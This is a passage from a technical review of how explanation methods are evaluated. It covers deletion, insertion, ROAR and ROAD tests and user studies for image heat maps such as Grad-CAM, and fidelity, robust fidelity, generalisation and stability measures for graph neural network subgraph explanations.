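The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels changed. Suppose a picture has four patches and the probability starts at 0.9. Removing the patches in one map's order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.24. Another map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, with an area of about 0.54. The first map does better on this deletion test because its area is lower. For insertion, a higher area is better.

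### What to put in place of a pixel

A network always receives a full grid of numbers, so something has to replace each removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the replacement can affect the classification. If they add an oval region to a plain grey background, the network may classify the image as a balloon. For insertion they therefore start from a blurred picture, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

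Researchers still make this choice in different ways. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and uses two kinds of replacement. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so a large area is good in its deletion test. Averaging makes a result depend less on any one choice, but it can hide that different choices give different results.

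Patch size also affects the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a small region, while insertion favours spread-out maps, which add more secondary information early. A finer grid sharpens the maps from the paper's own method and improves their deletion score, while a coarser grid improves their insertion score. According to the paper, this is why RISE, which averages many random masks, does well at insertion and the paper's method does well at deletion.

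Even with a perfect replacement for the removed pixels, deletion and insertion tests can rank maps differently. Suppose a network recognises a cat only if it sees both of the cat's eyes, and a photograph shows two cats. One map marks both eyes of the first cat, and another marks one eye of each cat. The first map scores better on insertion, which keeps only the marked parts, because it keeps a complete pair of eyes. The second map scores better on deletion, which removes the marked parts, because neither cat is left with both eyes. Deleting the parts marked by the first map would leave the second cat intact, so the network would still recognise a cat.

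Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and between each of them and a third. The third checks whether an explanation's scores correctly predict how the output changes when the input does. They argue that "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, so researchers have to justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for. For example, someone who wants to know what would change the network's answer should care more about deletion than insertion.

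Any of these scores should be compared with the score for a random order. Mandal and colleagues ran the insertion test on their crop-disease network, and the two kinds of map they tried scored 0.932 and 0.925, while a random order scored 0.902. The maps did better than chance, but most of the score came from how easily the network recognised partly restored leaves. The test therefore gives only modest support to their claim that the network relied on the diseased parts.

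A good average score is also a poor guide to the quality of a single map. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using methods from psychological testing. They ranked several saliency methods on each picture and measured whether the rankings agreed across pictures. They used a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and replaced pixels with either the mean colour or random colours.

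They found that the scores could be unreliable for individual maps and could change significantly with choices such as the replacement colour. Different measures of faithfulness also did not seem to measure the same thing. They did not include Grad-CAM in the comparison, but the problem lies in the tests, so it probably affects Grad-CAM's scores too.

### Retraining the network: ROAR

A network may fail on a picture full of grey holes simply because it has never seen one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on similarly damaged pictures reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information, so most of the original fall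 came from their unfamiliar look.

Hooker and colleagues tested heat maps with a method called ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed a map for every training and test picture, replaced the highest-ranked pixels, trained new networks from scratch, and measured the networks' accuracy. If the map found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. They trained five networks for each setting and also ran the reverse test, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels.

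| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy without the top 90% (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

In the removal test, three popular methods did worse than a random ranking. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, did far better. A similar method that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them also did well, but SmoothGrad, which averages them without squaring, did not.

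The last column complicates this conclusion because VarGrad has the best score in the removal test and the worst in the keeping test, while guided backpropagation has the opposite pattern. Hooker and colleagues prefer the removal test because it separates the methods more clearly. They observed that VarGrad tends to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can infer much of an object when scattered pixels are missing, but not when the whole object is. ROAR therefore probably gives compact maps better scores, whether or not the original network used every part of the marked region. Grad-CAM maps are compact, but Hooker and colleagues did not test them.

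A more basic objection is that ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, while the maps explain the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to a particular model. For the horse classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, a faithful map would mark the source tag in the corner of the photograph. A network retrained on photographs without the tag could still recognise the horse by its shape, so accuracy would hardly fall and ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score.

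Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the original one. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original model too. If it does not fall, other pixels may hold the same information, which removing more pixels should reveal. This argument works for redundant copies of the same evidence, but not for a network that relied on a shortcut while better evidence was available. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports that ROAR's results can contradict what theory predicts. ROAR also needs maps for the whole dataset, so it cannot test a single map.

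### Filling the holes: ROAD

Retraining also creates a problem, because the network can learn from the holes themselves. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the grey hole is where the object was, and a retrained network can use the hole's position to get the answer. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

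Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested how much the pattern of removed pixels reveals about an image's class. They trained a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels a method had selected in CIFAR-10 images. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

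Their remedy is to make the holes hard to find. They estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\left(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}\right) + \tfrac1{12}\left(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}\right)$$

If a neighbouring pixel is also missing, its value is another unknown, so filling a large hole means solving a system of linear equations. Adding a little random noise then hides the regular pattern that the formula would leave.

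This makes the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant colour and retrained the network, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. For example, SmoothGrad combined with integrated gradients was originally the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other, but it was the best in both with the new filling.

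The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94 depending on the order. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called their test ROAD (remove and debias). Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with about 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD also tests the original network, so the objection about new networks no longer applies.

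ROAD still has limitations. Its main results come from small images, although Rong and colleagues found support for them on larger photographs of food. It is probably better suited to scattered pixels than to Grad-CAM maps, which usually mark one large region. Filling such a region from its edges leaves a smooth patch that looks little like a photograph. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another option, Eval-X, which trains a single substitute network on images with random pixels missing. This training prepares the network for missing pixels, but it is again not the network that the maps explain.

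### Asking people

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with online workers. In the first, 43 workers saw explanations of photographs that contained objects from two classes and had to say which class each explanation showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. If they had only two options, guessing would give about 50%, so only Guided Grad-CAM helped them. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM's maps differ visibly between classes, but it doesn't show that the network used the highlighted parts, because people can recognise a cat in a map either way.

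In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet. Both networks had given the correct answer for every picture, so the workers could judge them only by their explanations. They rated VGG-16's reliability relative to AlexNet's on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

The workers identified the better network with both methods, so Grad-CAM accounts for only part of the effect. The workers may also have preferred VGG-16's explanations because those looked cleaner. The fine detail in both kinds of picture comes from guided backpropagation, whose output hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues tested it with random weights.

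Later work tested whether heat maps help people do a task, with less favourable results. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) had people work with a classifier to label ImageNet pictures. Some saw heat maps, while others saw the three training pictures most similar to the one being labelled. Grad-CAM was the best of the heat-map methods for lay users on ImageNet, but in most cases the heat maps were no more useful than the similar pictures.

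The study repeated the comparison with machine-learning experts, and the similar pictures again helped more. Only five experts used Grad-CAM and six used the similar pictures, so this result is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the larger study. Scores from the pointing game and from overlap with labelled boxes also correlated poorly with how accurate people and the classifier were together. A method that scores better at localisation may therefore not help its users more.

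Recent user studies often ask participants for their opinions of heat maps. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants chose the heat map they found clearest and most accurate from several, including Grad-CAM's. They were told to prefer maps that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification.

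Participants in such studies cannot see which pixels the network used, so their ratings reflect how well a map fits their expectations. High trust can be harmful if the map is wrong. Studies that measure whether people catch a network's mistakes are more informative, because there is a correct answer to compare each response with.

### The same maps under different tests

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much these choices matter in a medical task. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions, then ran deletion tests, in which lower scores are better, on seven kinds of map. They replaced patches with an extreme black value, an extreme white value or the lowest value in the scan. They also used attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch, so no replacement is needed.

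| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients for the class. This method and Grad-CAM did best with every replacement. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the two changes with the replacement, but they differ by at most 0.01, well within the margins of error. The bigger effect is in the black column, where no method clearly beats a random order. The black value was far outside the range of real scans, so the network's confidence dropped sharply whichever patches were removed. With attention masking, the same Grad-CAM maps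 were far better than random.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here, but Draelos and Carin's proof in its favour does not cover this kind of network.

Grad-CAM's advantage also depended heavily on having a specific class to explain. Some attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues compared them with versions of the other methods averaged over the three classes. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion score with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random and worse than the 0.413 for ordinary attention rollout, a method that uses no gradients. The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of 116 test scans correctly, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Its warning about replacement values is more general, because it agrees with what Hooker and colleagues found on photographs.

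A test can also give different results as the network improves. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT to 90 saved states of three kinds of convolutional network, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. CRAFT breaks the network's activations into recurring patterns, or concepts, and estimates how much each one matters to the prediction.

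The correlation between importance scores and the effect of removing features showed no consistent trend with accuracy for either Grad-CAM or CRAFT. Two other measures, based on removing the most important concepts with and without retraining, rose with accuracy for CRAFT on ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny, but not on VGG-16. Göller and colleagues conclude that the more complex networks generally give more faithful explanations as their accuracy improves. Their results don't support this conclusion for Grad-CAM, because they applied only the correlation measure to it.

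Even for CRAFT, the rise may be partly due to the networks rather than the explanations. Both rising measures depend on how far performance falls after removal, and the performance of a network that is right only 10% of the time cannot fall far.

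## How are subgraph explanations tested, and what differs from images?

A box that a person draws around a cat can serve as a rough correct answer for testing image explanations, but few people could mark the correct part of a graph. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that users find it hard to see what graphs have in common, and that there is no agreed way to evaluate explanations. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, adds that true explanations are harder to collect for graphs because the inputs are abstract.

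Researchers test subgraph explanations either by building graphs in which they have inserted the correct explanation or by removing parts of a graph and measuring how the network's output changes.

### Planted motifs

According to Tortorella (2025), the usual test starts with a dataset annotated with correct explanations. Many such datasets come from *GNNExplainer*. One of them, Tree-Cycles, is an eight-level balanced binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached at random places. A graph network learns to tell the ring nodes from the tree nodes. Because the nodes have no informative features, the network has to use the structure. The correct explanation for a ring node is its ring. Tree-Grid is built the same way, but with three-by-three grids instead of rings.

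The test measures whether an explainer gives edges in the motif higher weights than other edges. By this measure, GNNExplainer outperformed the alternatives by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. The alternatives were a gradient method, similar to a saliency map, and the attention weights of a graph attention network. That network was trained separately, so the comparison with attention weights involved two different models.

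Accuracy can overstate an explainer's performance when the motif is small. Suppose 6 of 100 edges form the motif and an explainer selects 6 others. It has wrongly included 6 edges and missed 6, but its accuracy is still 88%. *BAGEL* reports that earlier work found accuracy too optimistic for this reason and proposed precision instead. Precision, the share of selected edges that belong to the motif, is zero in this example.

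For molecules, the correct explanation comes from chemical knowledge rather than a planted motif. Several papers count the nitro group as the correct explanation for mutagenic molecules in a dataset they call MUTAG. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) found that some of these papers used a larger dataset, Mutagenicity, instead. In the original MUTAG, every molecule has a nitro group, so its presence cannot distinguish the two classes. A simple rule based on how many neighbours the atoms have reaches 89% accuracy on MUTAG.

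### A network may not need the motif

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object that a network can predict the right label without using the planted motif. A faithful explanation would then leave the motif out and get a low score. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several ways this can happen. The network may treat one class as the default and use only evidence for the other. Part of a motif may also be enough for it to predict the label.

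Müller and colleagues found both problems by building a graph network that people can read. Each node is in one of a few states, and each layer updates that state based on the node's current state and how many of its neighbours are in each state. After training, they replaced the small neural networks that made these updates with decision trees. The resulting network classified every test graph or node correctly on two common benchmarks, and people could read how it did so from the trees.

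On BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a house or a ring, the last tree predicted "house" if at least five nodes were in the "house" state and "ring" otherwise. The network had never learned to recognize a ring, so an explainer that highlighted the ring would get a perfect score for a structure the network did not use.

On Tree-Cycles, the network made its decision after two layers, so each node received information only from nodes up to two edges away. The opposite node of a six-node ring is three edges away, so no node had information about its whole ring. The network had instead learned that ring nodes have neighbours with exactly two connections, which are rare in the tree. For a typical ring node, only four of the ring's six edges were within reach. An explanation with exactly those four edges would appear to miss a third of the correct answer.

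These results show that the shortcuts exist and that training can lead a network to use them. Because they come from an unusual type of network, they do not show that ordinary graph networks use the same shortcuts.

Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, deliberately built a shortcut into some versions of their dataset, MixMotif. The dataset has 3,000 graphs, each with a motif attached to a larger base graph. In the biased versions, certain motifs tend to appear with certain types of base graph, so a network can use the base graph as a clue. PGExplainer gave similar explanations for networks trained on clean and biased data, and both closely matched the motifs. If the biased network did rely on the base graph, PGExplainer's explanations failed to show it, yet they would have scored well on a test that compares explanations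 with the motifs.

An explainer can also find the motif without using the network. Personalised PageRank ranks edges using a random walk that keeps restarting at the node being explained. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found in *GraphFramEx* that, of twelve methods, it gave the most accurate explanations on the artificial datasets from *GNNExplainer*. The motif always surrounds the node, so a method that favours nearby edges is likely to find it.

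### Better benchmarks

Faber and colleagues still recommend artificial data, but with tasks designed to avoid these problems. They proposed three, called infection, community and negative evidence. Amara and colleagues encourage others to use these tasks because they reflect the complexity of real data better than the older datasets.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) instead offers ShapeGGen, a generator that produces many kinds of graphs with known explanations. It is meant to rule out redundant explanations, explanations that a trivial method could find, and networks too weak to have learned the task. One dataset made with it has 750 graphs, and half contain triangles. To make the other half, the researchers generated graphs with triangles and removed one random edge from each triangle. The two classes are therefore very similar apart from the triangles, which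 leaves fewer shortcuts, though a network could still use the slightly lower number of edges in the graphs without triangles.

*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules with labels whose reasons are known. It criticises earlier tests for relying on artificial data or simplified tasks, and it found that existing explainers had limitations on its own tasks.

These benchmarks make it more likely that the network uses the intended evidence, but they can't guarantee it, because the correct answer still comes from the rule behind the labels. A readable network like that of Müller and colleagues avoids this problem, since the correct answer comes from the network itself. However, they found it hard to fit a decision tree to datasets with many input features, such as Cora.

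### Removing the explanation, or everything else

Most real graphs have no known correct explanation. For these, researchers usually run the network again on part of the graph. Write $p(G)$ for the probability of the predicted class on the full graph $G$, and $S$ for the explanation. Two measures compare this probability with what remains after a cut:

$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = p(G) - p(G\setminus S), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = p(G) - p(S)$$

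Fidelity+ measures how much the model's prediction changes when the explanation is removed, and Fidelity− measures how much it changes when only the explanation is kept. A good explanation has high Fidelity+ and low Fidelity−. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, describe Fidelity+ as a measure of how necessary the explanation is and Fidelity− as a measure of how sufficient it is. Papers usually report averages over many graphs.

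Suppose a network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being toxic. The molecule has 24 bonds, and the explanation selects 6 of them. Without those bonds the probability is 0.30, and with only those bonds it is 0.85. Fidelity+ is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and Fidelity− is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Sparsity, the share of bonds left out, is 1 − 6/24 = 0.75.

Sparsity is necessary because the other two measures ignore size. If the explanation is the entire graph, Fidelity− is zero and Fidelity+ is usually high, although the explanation is uninformative. But with a fixed sparsity, larger graphs get larger explanations. At 0.75, a graph with 24 edges gets an explanation of 6 edges, but one with 400 edges gets 100, too many to take in. Amara and colleagues therefore cap every explanation at the same number of edges, which was 10 in their main tests.

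They also combine the two fidelity measures into a characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fidelity}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{Fidelity}^-}}$$

With equal weights, the score in the example is $2 \times 0.60 \times 0.95 / (0.60 + 0.95)$, or about 0.74. This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. If removing the explanation had lowered the probability by only 0.05, the score would have been about 0.10, while an ordinary average would have been 0.50.

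A correct explanation can therefore score poorly when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a molecule has two toxic groups, and the network predicts "toxic" with a probability of 0.90 if at least one is present. An explanation that marks one group is sufficient, so Fidelity− is 0. But removing that group leaves the other, so the probability stays at 0.90 and Fidelity+ is also 0. The characterization score is then 0 whenever Fidelity+ has nonzero weight. If the probability without either group is 0.10, marking both groups raises Fidelity+ to 0.80 and the score to 0.89, but makes the explanation larger.

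This may partly explain a pattern in Amara and colleagues' tests on ten real datasets. Most explainers had a Fidelity− close to zero, but only three of the twelve reached a Fidelity+ above 0.6 in any setting. In a large social or citation network, many neighbours may offer the same evidence. The tests also looked at predictions for single nodes, and a node keeps its own features when its edges are cut. If those features are enough for the prediction, almost any set of edges will look sufficient.

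Yuan, Yu, Gui and Ji compared the fidelity of real explainers with that of random edge importance scores, at sparsities of 0.6 and 0.7. The explainers generally did better, although some did worse than random on certain datasets. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the fidelity measures are correct. It is good evidence that the measures can separate most explainers from chance, but they could still rank those explainers in the wrong order.

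### One name for opposite tests

Papers use "fidelity" both for tests that remove the explanation and for tests that keep only the explanation. Pope and colleagues, who introduced the first version for graphs, defined it as the loss of accuracy after removal. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* defines it as how close the prediction for the explanation is to the prediction for the full graph. *On Structural Explanation of Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also tests whether the explanation alone preserves the predicted label. Fidelity+ usually refers to removing the explanation and Fidelity− to keeping it, but an appendix to Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reverses the two.

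A fidelity of 0.05 can therefore be excellent or very poor depending on the formula, so readers have to check which one each paper uses before comparing scores.

- Some papers measure the change in probability, while others count how often the predicted label changes. The second version misses a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 if the label stays the same.
- *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses absolute differences, so an explanation that raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 gets a Fidelity− of 0.09. With the signed formula above, it gets −0.09, which counts as better than perfect.
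- Amara and colleagues distinguish explaining the network from explaining the true labels. Suppose a network puts a biology paper under physics, and under chemistry once the explanation is removed. Its answer has changed, so the explanation mattered to the network. But both answers are wrong, so a measure based on the true label records no change.

For judging faithfulness, the network's own prediction is the right reference.

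### Why removal does more damage to a graph

Covering part of an image with a grey patch can cause an image network to make errors, but the pixel grid stays intact and the network still applies the same filter weights everywhere, while removing an edge from a graph changes how a graph network computes, because information passes between nodes along edges.

In Kipf and Welling's type of network, cutting an edge also changes the weights of other messages. Cutting the bond between the nitrogen and the carbon ring in nitrobenzene, for example, lowers the nitrogen's connection count from 4 to 3, including its connection to itself. The weight on the nitrogen's own features in the next layer then rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the messages from the two oxygens become about 15% stronger, even though the nitrogen–oxygen bonds are intact.

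The cut also splits the molecule into two pieces that can no longer exchange messages. An edge carries messages in every layer, so a three-layer network loses three rounds of them, and other nodes can't pass on the information they carried. The nitrogen and the carbon are also each missing a bond, so the remaining graph is not a complete molecule.

Keeping only the explanation can change the graph even more. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the nitro group, an explanation with only two edges. Deleting all other bonds in nitrobenzene but keeping the atoms leaves one three-atom piece and six isolated carbons. The training data contained nothing like this, so the network's output may be wrong even if the nitro group was exactly what it used on the full molecule.

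Image tests have partial remedies for this, such as blurring the missing region or filling it in from nearby pixels, as ROAD does. Filling in is harder for graphs because an edge is either present or absent, with no values in between as there are for pixels, and its absence is also information. *GInX-Eval* fine-tunes the network on graphs with edges removed, much as ROAR retrains image networks. Both methods have the drawback that the network they test is no longer the one the explanation describes.

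### Robust fidelity: removing only a few edges

Zheng and colleagues keep the original network and make the cuts smaller. Let $E_\alpha$ be an operation that keeps each edge of a graph with probability $\alpha$ and drops it otherwise, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over random draws and graphs. The new measures are

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\Big[p(G) - p\big(G - E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)\Big]$$

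$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\Big[p(G) - p\big(S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - S)\big)\Big]$$

The first test removes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the explanation. The second keeps the whole explanation and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the other edges. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, these are the ordinary Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, nothing is removed, so every explanation scores zero. Zheng and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9, so each test removes on average a tenth of the edges it can remove. In the molecule with 24 bonds, the first test removes an average of 0.6 of the 6 selected bonds, and the second removes an average of 1.8 of the other 18. They used 50 samples for the estimate.

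The test of the measures used damaged versions of the planted motif, with 0% to 90% of its edges removed and 0% to 90% of the edges outside it added. Each measure was then compared with the edit distance, the number of edge changes that separate an explanation from the true motif. As this distance grows, a good Fidelity+ should fall, giving a rank correlation of −1, and a good Fidelity− should rise, giving a correlation of 1.

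The table covers two types of network. GCN is Kipf and Welling's, and GIN adds up the neighbours' features without scaling them.

| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust version | Fidelity− | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
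| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The ordinary measures are unreliable here. On Tree-Cycles, they tended to score the more damaged explanations higher with both networks. The robust measures were almost perfect in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, all the measures ranked the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on that task. Alternatively, the network may not have used the whole grid, in which case the planted motif would be the wrong standard.

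The near-perfect correlations are less impressive than they look. Zheng and colleagues calculated each one across only six levels of motif-edge removal, averaging several explanations at each level and holding the share of added edges constant. The correlations therefore show whether a measure responds to missing motif edges, but not whether it penalises unnecessary ones. The researchers acknowledge that robust fidelity ignores the size of the explanation, so the full graph would still get an excellent score.

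Small cuts also make redundancy harder to detect. In the molecule with two toxic groups, suppose each group has two bonds and stops working if it loses either. With both groups marked, removing each bond with a probability of 0.1 breaks a given group 19% of the time and both groups only 3.6% of the time. Robust Fidelity+ is then about 0.036 × 0.80, or 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary version. An explanation that marks only one group scores zero, and the noise of 50 samples could easily hide the difference between zero and 0.03. Robust fidelity is therefore safer when large cuts confuse the network, but ordinary fidelity is more informative when redundancy matters.

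### Judging an explanation by how well it generalises

Zhang and colleagues propose a different test, the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS). They argue that an explanation should identify what causes the label, and that a network guided by those causes should keep working when the data change. EGS measures this in several steps.

They first divide a dataset into four parts by some property, such as molecular weight, and train a network on one part. An explainer then scores the graphs, and Zhang and colleagues extract the connected pattern that it highlights most often. They mark every occurrence of this pattern in the graphs of the positive class as relevant. Next, they train a new network with a penalty on its gradients at all other nodes, which pushes it to ignore them. Finally, they test the new network on the other three parts of the dataset. The score is the percentage by which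 it outperforms a network trained without guidance:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%$$

If guidance raises the accuracy on unfamiliar graphs from 0.70 to 0.77, the score is 10%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two artificial and two molecular datasets. They first checked the idea by using known correct explanations as guidance. In the main results, the scores for the 32 combinations of dataset, property and training part were all positive, from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each figure is the highest of the scores on the three remaining parts, which makes positive results more likely even if guidance has no effect on average.

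Explanations from eight explainers generally helped less than the correct ones. On mutagenic molecules sorted by weight, most explainers improved generalisation, but one that multiplies the input by its gradient made it worse in two of the four cases. On graphs with triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero, which reflects the procedure as much as the explainers. Zhang and colleagues trace the zeros to the pattern-extraction step. The most common pattern was often a chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as relevant and the guidance had no effect.

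The EGS also measures something different from fidelity. If a network relied on a spurious feature, a faithful explanation would mark that feature, but guiding a new network towards it would harm generalisation. The explanation would therefore score low even though it described the original network accurately. This makes the test suitable for a chemist who wants to learn what makes molecules toxic, but not for an engineer trying to find out why a particular network fails. The test also evaluates one typical pattern per explainer rather than the explanations of individual graphs.

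### Stability

An explanation should not change much when the graph changes slightly and the network's behavior stays the same. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a measure of the largest difference between a node's explanation masks before and after many small changes. Zhao and colleagues instead ran explainers five times on the same graphs and measured how much the selected edges varied.

Stability is useful only together with other tests. PageRank is perfectly stable, but it gives the same explanation for every network, so it cannot reflect what a particular network learned. Explanations can also vary without being wrong, because redundant evidence can allow more than one correct explanation. Li, Zhou and colleagues also list a graph version of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, which PageRank would fail.

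### Image and graph tests compared

| | Heat maps for images | Subgraph explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unit removed | a pixel, patch or region | an edge, or a node with its edges or features |
| Filler | a constant colour, a blur or an estimate from nearby pixels | usually none for edges; zeros or typical values for node features; sometimes noise in place of messages |
| Ground truth | boxes and outlines that people draw around objects | planted motifs, or chemical groups that define the label |
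| Human check | most people can see whether the heat is on the object | experts can judge some molecules; hardly anyone can judge a citation network |
| Control of size | the score covers every share of pixels from none to all, or a fixed share | a fixed sparsity or a maximum number of edges |

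## Do subgraph explainers beat gradient methods on the same graphs?

Neither kind of method wins consistently. In studies that ran both on the same trained networks, the best method changed with the network's architecture, the task and the measure. The results are also hard to compare because most gradient methods in these studies score nodes, while most methods designed for graphs score edges.

### Finding a planted shape

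In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) ran twelve explainers on eight types of graph network and six artificial datasets. To compare all methods on nodes, they gave each node the average score of its edges. They also discarded explanations whose scores were almost all equal.

One dataset, Grid, has 1,000 random graphs, half of them with a 3-by-3 grid attached, and the network has to tell which graphs have one. Plausibility is the chance that a random node from the grid scores higher than a random node from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

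| Method | What it scores | GCN | GIN | Set2Set | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nodes | 0.61 | discarded | 0.20 | discarded |
| Gradient | edges | 0.95 | – | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | nodes | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | edges | 0.53 | – | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | nodes | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.66 | discarded |
| GNNExplainer | edges | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
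| PGExplainer | edges | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.70 | discarded |
| SubgraphX | subgraphs | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| RG-Explainer | subgraphs | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

A dash means the study gives no score. Set2Set has the same kind of layers as GCN but uses a small recurrent network, instead of averaging, to combine the final node features. GraphConv uses separate learned weights for a node's own features and for its neighbours'. RG-Explainer learns to build a subgraph step by step through reinforcement learning.

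Grad-CAM beat GNNExplainer on all three networks where both gave usable explanations. This study's version of Grad-CAM uses the gradient at each node rather than the average over nodes. Averaging would make no difference on the GCN network. That network averages the node features before its fully connected layers, so the gradient at the last graph layer is the same at every node.

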